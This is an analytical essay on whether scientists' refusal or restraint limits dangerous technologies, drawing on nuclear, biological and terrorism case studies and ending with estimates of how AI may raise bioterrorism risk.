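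People were still dying in the war every day, and the United States planned to invade Japan on 1 November. Officials expected enormous losses. A scientist who thought the bomb could end the war in a week had a serious reason to finish it, since both Japanese and American lives were at stake. The Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of the year without the bomb or an invasion. Historians still argue about this conclusion, and it was not available to the scientists at Los Alamos in July 1945.

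Members of the Scientific Panel also reported a longer-term argument, which they largely shared, that other countries would learn to make nuclear weapons whatever the United States did. If the world first learned about the bomb from a secret file or a test in the desert, governments might not take it seriously until two of them had large arsenals. A single terrible use might frighten them into preventing war altogether. This is a moral argument, but it is uncomfortable because it treats the people of a city as a means of educating everyone else.

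Teller and Oppenheimer thought that scientists had no special right to overrule an elected government. Stimson and Truman knew more about Japan and the war than any physicist, and most people would not want weapons experts to set their country's military policy. Deferring to the government can be a way to avoid responsibility, especially when secrecy keeps voters from knowing that there is anything to decide, but it can also come from sincere respect for democracy.

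Scientists also had to stay to be heard. Everyone who wrote the Franck Report or signed the petition was still working for the project. If they had all left with Rotblat, and been ordered to keep silent as he was, nobody inside the project would have argued for a demonstration of the bomb.

This defence is weak on timing. Some of Rotblat's colleagues wanted to put off debating the bomb's use until after the test, and others until after the war. By then the decision would already have been made. People who joined to deter Hitler and stayed to defeat Japan may have had good reasons both times, but Feynman's remark suggests that some of them kept working without a reason before they found the second one.

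Even if most of those who stayed were conscientious people who had thought hard and reached a reasonable conclusion, the argument from character would be no stronger, because their consciences would have led them to finish the bomb. Rotblat did not claim to have a different character from theirs. He wrote that he wasn't an absolute pacifist and that, if a similar situation arose, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

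## Whether refusal by the ablest changes the outcome

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, and nothing suggests that his departure delayed the atomic bomb. A refusal might achieve more if it came earlier, if many people joined it, or if the person refusing knew something nobody else did.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose N groups could each make something dangerous, and each would go ahead with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

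With 20 groups and a q of 5 percent, the chance that at least one group builds the technology is 64 percent, so somebody will probably build it even though each group is very likely to refuse. If every group becomes twice as restrained, so that q drops to 2.5 percent, the chance falls to 40 percent. But if the technology then gets easier and 50 groups can build it, the chance rises to 72 percent, which is worse than at the start.

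| Capable groups | Chance that at least one goes ahead if q is 5% | Chance if q is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

Halving q roughly halves the risk when there are three groups, but reduces it by only about a fifth when there are fifty. If the number of groups grew from 20 to 50, q would have to fall from 2.5 percent to 1 percent to keep the risk at 40 percent.

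Real groups don't decide independently. If they all follow the same rule, they tend to all hold back or all go ahead, and the risk stays closer to q however many groups there are. Rivalry raises the risk, because a group that would have refused may go ahead when it hears that a competitor has started.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Early in 1939 there were very few capable groups. Physicists had just learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and the next question was whether the split released more neutrons, which could then split other nuclei. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, found that only two groups were doing the experiments to answer this, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris.

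Leo Szilard had worried about the dangers of nuclear research since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other, but his British colleagues found the idea of secrecy alien. When he later asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia to keep fission work secret, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

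By mid-March both groups had detected the neutrons. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but when Szilard and Edward Teller argued for delay, he agreed to follow the majority. Szilard's friends then obtained promises of support from a group in Washington and from two leading British physicists. Niels Bohr also agreed to cooperate, although he doubted secrecy could work.

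That left Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many, the crucial number for a chain reaction. On 31 March the team received a cabled request to hold back further results. They answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and on 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish.

He had several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he expected reactors long before bombs. Being first would help him raise money for reactors. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact when, as far as he could tell, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already announced the result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy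 for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, blamed a letter in the journal *Physical Review* instead, but the French cable mentions the news service.

The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army to offer it a weapon. Weart concludes that the French paper prompted their letter, as well as a separate German approach to the education ministry and the first official British work on uranium.

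Joliot was not reckless, and his decision fits a pattern that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Everyone in the group may mean well and be equally good at judging risks. But each makes some error, and when any one of them can act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. That person's error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

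The philosophers' remedy is for each member to defer to the group, for instance by acting only if a majority would. Unlike Joliot, Fermi did this. But the remedy works only if the majority is right. If physicists had voted in January 1939, most would probably have sided with Fermi against Szilard, and the rule would have favoured publishing.

Secrecy did take hold a year later. In February 1940 the editor of *Physical Review* acknowledged receiving Szilard's paper on a uranium-carbon reactor, which Szilard asked him not to print (Tate, 1940). That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce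 what we now call plutonium. In June, after two Berkeley physicists had published part of the route to plutonium without seeing its importance, Gregory Breit of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what the journals could print.

The carbon result was probably the most valuable secret. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems too strong, given how little the German army was willing to spend, but a working reactor might have made it willing to spend more. Withholding Turner's paper achieved less, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had the same idea in Germany by July.

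War explains much of the difference between the two years. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a scheme. The scheme was also better designed. A few editors controlled nearly everything that American physicists published, so nobody had to trust dozens of laboratories. Breit also promised that papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so authors kept the credit. Szilard had proposed paying young physicists who gave up a publication.

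*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that physicists, not generals, had started the secrecy. This was a real but limited achievement. It affected who could build the weapon but not whether anyone would, because the same physicists were pressing their own government to develop it. The advantage was also temporary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) contrasts two views of Szilard's efforts. Katja Grace thinks he had at best limited or ambiguous success, while Toby Ord is more sceptical and points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. After the war, former project scientists argued that secrecy could only slightly slow another nuclear power, according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today.

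### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

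The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted American restraint to depend on whether the Soviet Union would join a pledge.

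The scientists who advised against building the Super thought they could probably make it, and put the chance of doing so within five years at better than even. They were not pacifists. In the same document they asked for more atomic bombs and for smaller ones to use on the battlefield. Conant had worked on poison gas, and Oppenheimer and Fermi had advised using the atomic bomb on Japan. The group opposed the Super largely because of what it would do to people, which makes this one of the clearest cases of ethical restraint by scientists at the top of their field.

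The attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb failed within three months. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could not settle the question itself and referred it to the president. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Fermi spent part of that summer at Los Alamos calculating whether the existing design would work.

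For a year, it looked as if refusal by the ablest scientists would not change the outcome of the hydrogen bomb program. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a witness at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing recalled that Truman had approved the bomb before there was a clear technical plan, and that adding people would not have sped up the work before early 1951. Then Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon partly powered by fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

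The objections of eight eminent scientists affected the outcome less than one good idea from two others. A weapons project can lose many able people and still succeed if it keeps, or later attracts, the few who solve its central problem.

Oppenheimer explained his change of mind at the 1954 hearing. When you see "something that is technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. By "sweet" he meant a solution so neat and clearly workable that scientists can't resist carrying it out. The 1949 design was clumsy, and nobody could show that it would ignite. Oppenheimer said he could hardly imagine that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known of the 1951 design, which was technically sweet.

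If this is accurate, the committee's restraint depended partly on the weapon being technically unattractive. But Oppenheimer was defending himself against the suspicion that he had opposed the bomb out of disloyalty, so he had reason to make his objections sound technical. He still admitted, in the exchange that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints, that he had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* gives another reason for his reversal, that he had come to see a Soviet hydrogen bomb as inevitable. Both reasons could have influenced him, and both give reason to doubt that scientists will stay opposed once a design works.

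### The boycott of missile defence money

Unlike the committee, which gave its advice in secret, American physicists in the 1980s refused in public and in large numbers. President Reagan had proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983, and the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was offering money to universities. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund had begun circulating a pledge among Cornell University faculty that June. In the wording published by the American Physical Society (APS), signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised neither to seek nor to accept its funds.

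According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The magazine OPN reprints a September 1986 report of more than 6,500 signers, including 57 percent of the professors in the top 20 physics departments. That October, the *Christian Science Monitor* put the figures at nearly 7,000 and nearly 60 percent.

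This rate of refusal among very able people is far above the 25 percent in the earlier calculation, which was based on a correlation of 0.2 between mastery and restraint. But signing the pledge was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. A professor who signed kept his post and could look for money elsewhere. Staff at government and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, and for some of them the same promise would have meant leaving. A dozen prominent scientists therefore wrote a separate petition for them that only asked Congress to limit the programme.

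Concern for others was only part of the motive. A random telephone survey of 549 physicists found that 54 percent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent did not. Two thirds doubted that it could protect the whole population. More approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber, so their opposition to SDI was not a general objection to weapons work.

The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. Simon Worden, an SDI official, replied that very little of the program's research was basic and that few people in the wider technical and engineering communities had signed. Physics Today noted that a growing share of physics research was receiving money from SDI or the Pentagon while the signatures accumulated.

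The organisers also wanted to deny the programme the appearance of scientific support, and they probably had more success there. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement whose members moved between scientific and political argument. Physicists also attacked SDI through ordinary technical work. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* describes a report by an American Physical Society panel that cast doubt on plans to deploy a simple system early. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but the boycott deserves only a small and uncertain part of the credit, because the Cold War ended, the costs were enormous and the technology was very difficult.

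### Matthew Meselson and the end of American biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist famous for showing how DNA copies itself, had more success without refusing anything. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, as a government consultant in 1963. An officer showed him a building for making anthrax spores and said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want mass killing to stay expensive, because a cheap weapon would let almost any country threaten the United States.

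Meselson spent years putting this argument to officials. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. He often had lunch in the same Harvard building as Henry Kissinger, who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. When they ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November.

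Nixon left open whether the ban covered toxins, the poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, urged Kissinger to treat them as biological weapons. Kissinger's memorandum favoured allowing toxins that chemists had synthesised, but Nixon chose to ban them all. Meselson says Kissinger told him that the only section of the paper that had mattered to the president was the one about his credibility. Meselson had built that section around a line from a newspaper editorial writer, who asked how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

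Meselson's memory is imperfect (he credits Reagan with a proposal from Nixon's time), and people tend to remember their own part in events as larger than it was. But his letter to Kissinger survives, and the Nixon Foundation mentions the airport meeting. It adds that Nixon's National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary. The government had nuclear weapons, so it would lose little by giving up the biological ones, as Meselson was urging.

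Within about two years Yuri Ovchinnikov, also a gifted molecular scientist with access to his country's leaders, was pushing the Soviet government in the opposite direction, and he succeeded too. The two cases support the idea that a few able people can change what a state does, but not that the change will usually be for the better.

### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists have twice tried to agree among themselves on limits before a technology matured. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacterium might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of gene splicing, and as far as anyone knows, those researchers complied.

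In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biology, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976.

The scientists at Asilomar only postponed parts of their research until they could do them more safely. The dangers they feared did not occur, and the government later relaxed the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can coordinate a delay, but not that their delay prevented a disaster. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet programme was starting to use the new genetics to develop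 them.

The second attempt concerns mirror life. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to make one, and on funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

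Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Most of the others behind the warning had little to give up, since they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. A harder disagreement emerged at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, over the steps that lead to one. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, might produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but building it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Researchers who oppose making the bacterium can still sincerely want to build the ribosome.

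### What the successes had in common

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why restraint worked.

| Case | Who could do it | Money already committed | Alternative | Funder or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Two groups | Little | None for the French | Not involved |
| Fission papers, 1940 | A few laboratories | Little | Publish later, keep the credit | Left it to scientists and editors |
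| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Two states | Little on the Super itself | Atomic bombs | Overruled the scientists |
| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Many universities, laboratories and companies | A great deal | Other grants | Pressed ahead |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | One government deciding for itself | A great deal | Nuclear weapons | Ended the programme |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | A small number of laboratories | Little | Safer versions of the same work | Made the rules a condition of funding |

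Restraint worked best when few groups could do the work, they agreed to hold back before anyone had invested heavily, they lost little by giving it up, and someone with money or authority enforced the decision. Mirror life meets the first three conditions so far.

The hydrogen bomb suggests that the last condition, authority over the decision, matters most. In 1949 few people could build one, the United States had barely started, and the government's scientific advisers argued that atomic bombs would deter an attack just as well. Truman overruled them, and the work went ahead. In 1969 Nixon closed the US biological weapons programme, even though it was large and already had factories. Staff at AI companies who call for slower development face the same problem as the advisers of 1949, because their employers and governments can proceed without them. The fission committee of 1940 is a partial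 exception, but it worked through journal editors, who had an authority over publication that no single laboratory had.

These are a handful of famous cases, and the conditions are easier to see with hindsight.

### What delay and example are worth

A defender of the effect premise can argue that refusal matters if it delays a dangerous technology, even when so many groups could build it that refusing seems pointless. If q is the chance that a group goes ahead in any one year, then with 20 groups and a q of 5 percent, the average wait until one of them acts is about a year and a half. Halving q extends the wait to about two and a half years. With three groups, the same change extends it from about 7 years to about 14.

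A year's delay can be valuable if people use it. Biologists worked out safety rules in the roughly seven months between the 1974 letter and Asilomar. Delay can also do less harm than people expect. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had every reason to defend the hydrogen bomb, but in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged the 1949 advice against developing it basically correct. Delay helps only if a worse group doesn't use the time to catch up, and fear of that led Szilard to press for the atomic bomb.

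The other reply is that refusal sets an example. The six members of the 1949 majority hoped to limit war "by example", and an example could in principle lower q in every group at once, unlike separate acts of conscience. Setting an example did not work between the superpowers. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. The Soviet Union also expanded its biological weapons programme even though the United States had renounced such weapons.

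Setting an example has worked better among scientists who belong to the same institutions. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Science Council of Japan promised in 1950 never to take part in research for war, repeated the promise in 1967, and reaffirmed it in 2017 after the defence ministry began offering money to universities. Many German universities have similar rules. Altmann and colleagues advocate keeping these rules, but they also document the pressure against them since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a large German physics laboratory, opened a discussion about whether to allow military research there, and opponents started a petition to stop them.

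## Experts who attack alone

If the character of experts protects society anywhere, it should protect against lone attacks. No one offers a lone attacker the work, so he must want the deaths himself and have the skill to cause them. The physicists who boycotted missile defence money, by contrast, turned down an offer that other people accepted.

### Why skilled people might seldom want to kill

Amodei starts from a 2000 essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies would let individuals do harm that had once required large-scale programmes. Amodei takes from this that killing on a huge scale requires both motive and ability. Someone with the training to release a plague has a career to lose and tends to be disciplined and stable, and would attack only out of pure malice, an intense grievance or some mental disturbance. Most people with such motives lack the discipline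 for the training. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon.

Amodei's argument about lone attackers is plausible, but it doesn't rely on experts caring about victims. A virologist who holds back only because prison would end his career is not showing ethical restraint, so Amodei could be right even if the disposition premise is false. His argument also makes safety depend on the expert's circumstances, which can change if a career fails or a stable person becomes ill.

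Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei. He replies that if an attack takes great skill, almost everyone who succeeds will be skilled, even if skilled people are the least likely to try. Suppose one in a thousand experts wants to attack, compared with one in a hundred other people. If only experts can succeed, every successful attacker will be an expert, even though other people are ten times as likely to want to attack.

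### The exceptions

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving to a cabin in Montana. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He had resigned nine years before the first bomb, so he no longer had the career that Amodei expects to restrain people. His mathematics was also of little use for making weapons. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports the view that Kaczynski might have tried to use a virus if modern biology had been more accessible.

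Bruce Ivins is a harder case for Amodei. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland and had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Ivins sent the letters and acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

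According to the department, Ivins's vaccine programme was failing, he feared it would end, and the attacks revived it. If that was his motive, his career gave him a reason to attack rather than holding him back. Lawfare reports that a panel of behavioural experts later found that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Yet he had kept his job and his access to anthrax. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) adds that nobody on the panel believed in a "bioterrorist profile" that could identify such people.

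The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than investigators first claimed. They traced the anthrax to a flask he maintained. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a scientific committee found genetic similarities consistent with this but could not rule out other sources. The committee's chair called the evidence "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). A government audit, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), found that the FBI had no framework to standardise its genetic tests, so each of its four contractors developed its own tests differently.

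Neither review judged whether Ivins was guilty. In a statement published by the Department of Justice, the FBI responded to the first review that the whole investigation had identified him, not just the science. The other evidence included his late nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing, which he could not explain. His lawyer said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*). The FBI had also investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and then excluded him. Ivins is still the most likely culprit. If it was somebody else, that person was probably an expert too, because very few people could have made spores so pure.

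In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, was not a scientist, but his followers included chemists, physicists and doctors, and one of the five men who released the gas was a heart surgeon. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed. (Amodei mistakenly calls him the cult's leader.) Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million in recent dollars on weapons of mass destruction. Endo's failure despite that spending supports the skill premise, at least for biology in the 1990s.

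But Aum also got around the obstacle Amodei describes, which is that motive and skill rarely occur in the same person. That may not matter when a group can combine one person's motive with other people's skill. Aum's scientists had joined a religious movement, and its leader then wanted weapons from them. In that respect they were more like the young doctors at Biopreparat than like Kaczynski.

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company, and he took designs for the company's centrifuges back to Pakistan. His part in building Pakistan's bomb made him a national hero. From the late 1980s his network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in 2004 but later withdrew the confession, and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

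Khan had fame, a secure position and a lot to lose, and nothing suggests that he wanted to kill anyone. He could profit by selling the ability to governments and leave its use to them. Amodei's argument doesn't cover experts like him, because they don't need a motive to kill.

### Engineers in violent movements

Four notorious cases can't show whether experts attack more or less often than other people. Research on the education of terrorists does compare rates, but it mostly looks at which subject people studied, not how good they were at it.

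The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog gathered the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They could trace the education of 284, of whom 196 had been to university. They knew the subject for 178, and 78 of these, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, compared with only about 18 percent of male students in the same countries. Just 23 of the militants had studied medicine or science.

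The pattern also appeared among militants based in the West. In Gambetta and Hertog's 2016 book, *Engineers of Jihad*, 45 percent of 71 such militants with a known university background had enrolled in engineering. The Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* puts the figure for the general Western population at 16.2 percent. But Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing groups in Europe, Japan and Latin America, where students of law and the humanities dominated. They did find some on the far right, including 6 of 29 German and Austrian extremists with a known higher education.

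Gambetta and Hertog reject the obvious explanation for this finding, that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs. They told Good Authority, a political science website, that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical roles, and that only 15 percent of engineers with a known role made bombs. If so, most of these engineers did work that needed no engineering, and Amodei's reply about educated terrorists doesn't explain the finding.

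Gambetta and Hertog think frustrated ambition is part of the answer. Engineering degrees were prestigious and hard to get into in much of the Middle East, but from the 1970s many graduates could not find the jobs they had been led to expect. Cherif (2016), in a review of the book, notes that the disappointment was worst for students from poor families who had hoped to rise through education. Saudi Arabia, where engineers easily found work, was the exception to the pattern. Only 2 of 20 Saudi militants with a known degree subject were engineers. This supports Amodei's view that people with good prospects have too much to lose, but it also suggests that they can lose their restraint if they lose those prospects.

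Poor job prospects can't easily explain the Western cases, so Gambetta and Hertog also propose that a certain way of thinking attracts people both to engineering and to movements that promise a strict social order. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, a higher share than in any other field. Students showed the same pattern in their first years at university, so their teachers probably did not create it. If Gambetta and Hertog are right, technical fields can disproportionately attract people with the traits that extremists look for.

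Others are not convinced. Saman Fazeli, reviewing *Engineers of Jihad* in *The American Journal of Islam and Society*, argues that class and family expectations often decide what people study in the Middle East, so a degree is weak evidence of temperament. The Western figures are also based on few people. In Security Management's *Engineering Jihad?* (2009), the terrorism researcher Robert Leiken said there were perhaps "a couple of dozen" educated violent Islamists in Europe. Marc Sageman, another specialist, objected that militants arrested after 2003 were very different from earlier ones. Hertog agreed that far fewer of the later militants had degrees, but said that those who did still tended to be engineers.

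Most engineers are not masters of their field, and only a tiny share ever join a violent group. But the finding is some evidence against the view that technical training in itself makes people less dangerous.

### Three explanations for the same rarity

Experts very rarely commit mass murder alone. That could be because they have better dispositions than other people, because there are so few of them, or because hardly anyone, expert or not, wants to kill thousands of strangers. Only the first explanation supports the disposition premise.

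The rarity of biological attacks is good evidence that few biologists want to commit mass murder, but it doesn't show that biologists are less likely to want this than people in other occupations. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

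Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. One of his measures of extreme violence is the rate at which Americans try to assassinate their president, roughly one attempt a year for every ten million people. If the biologists attempted biological mass murder at that rate, we would expect about one attempt every 67 years. Several decades without an attempt are therefore almost no evidence of whether biologists are kinder than average.

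Violence that takes no special skill would be better evidence of disposition. Researchers could compare the rates of shootings by scientists and by other people of the same age, sex and income, and differences in ability would hardly matter. The Swedish study of conscripts comes fairly close. It found fewer violent convictions among more intelligent men, but it did not single out people at the top of a technical field.

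Researchers could also count all attempts, including failed ones. Righetti cites a database of 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of them seem to have had a degree in science or engineering, compared with about a tenth of the population in his model. That is some evidence against experts being more restrained, but 13 cases is a very small sample, and people with scientific training may simply be more likely to think of using biology. Public records also miss many attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, whereas some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

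Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards non-contagious weapons. A contagious disease could spread to their own supporters. If even terrorist organisations mostly avoid contagious weapons, the rarity of attacks by biologists probably owes more to a general lack of interest in mass murder than to any special virtue among biologists.

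Righetti and Amodei disagree about who is more likely to attempt a biological attack. Righetti assumes that in any year about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would seriously attempt to create a virus as a weapon, ten times his rate for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He reasons that biologists know the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding, so they are less likely to dismiss it. By his figures, PhDs are the larger threat even though more than four times as many graduates without doctorates could carry out such an attack.

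Amodei and Righetti could both be partly right, since Amodei is mainly discussing who wants to kill and Righetti who would choose this weapon. A biologist may be less likely than a plumber to become a murderer, but a biologist who does become one may be more likely to use a virus. Righetti's rates are informed guesses, and he says this part of his model will be especially hard to improve.

### How the number of capable people changes the risk

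Suppose that 10,000 people could carry out an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is about 1 percent, by the same formula that gave the risk from several groups of builders. If a million people could do it, the chance rises to about 63 percent, even if their character is no worse and each is just as unlikely to try.

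The table gives the yearly chance of at least one attempt for three numbers of capable people and three rates of trying.

| Capable people | One in ten million tries | One in a million tries | One in 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The newcomers might be more or less likely than the 10,000 experts to attempt an attack. If Amodei is right that less skilled people are more likely to have the motive, the risk with a million capable people would be higher than 63 percent. If the newcomers are instead ten times less likely to try than the experts, as Righetti assumes for science graduates, the risk would be about 10 percent, still ten times the original. It would stay near the original level only if the newcomers had almost no inclination to attack.

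### How AI changes the skill needed

Lone attackers have been few largely because attacks require skill, and AI could remove that requirement. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which researchers developed with 57 virologists. OpenAI's o3 model outscored about 95 percent of the human experts, who answered questions in their own specialities. According to the article, giving such skills to hundreds of millions of people would raise the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude.

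That conclusion assumes that a model that answers questions well can turn its users into capable virologists. Amodei more modestly writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He worries mainly that a model can guide someone through a long process and help when things go wrong, as technical support does. Someone like Asahara would then no longer need to recruit scientists.

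Righetti tried to turn results like these into a risk estimate. He imagined an AI system that enabled a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The number of people able to do this would rise from about 89,000 to about 981,000. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The risk would grow proportionally less than the number of people because he expects most of the newcomers to be less likely to try than those already able to. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar figures, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. His 1 percent estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 13 percent.

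Sceptics reply that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops people. Transformer describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site published early in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Some had help from a mid-2025 AI model and others only from the internet. Between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. Participants often said that YouTube had helped them most.

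The trial is better evidence than a written test, because people had to do the work with their hands. But only around nine people can have completed the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. AI companies have also released much stronger models since then.

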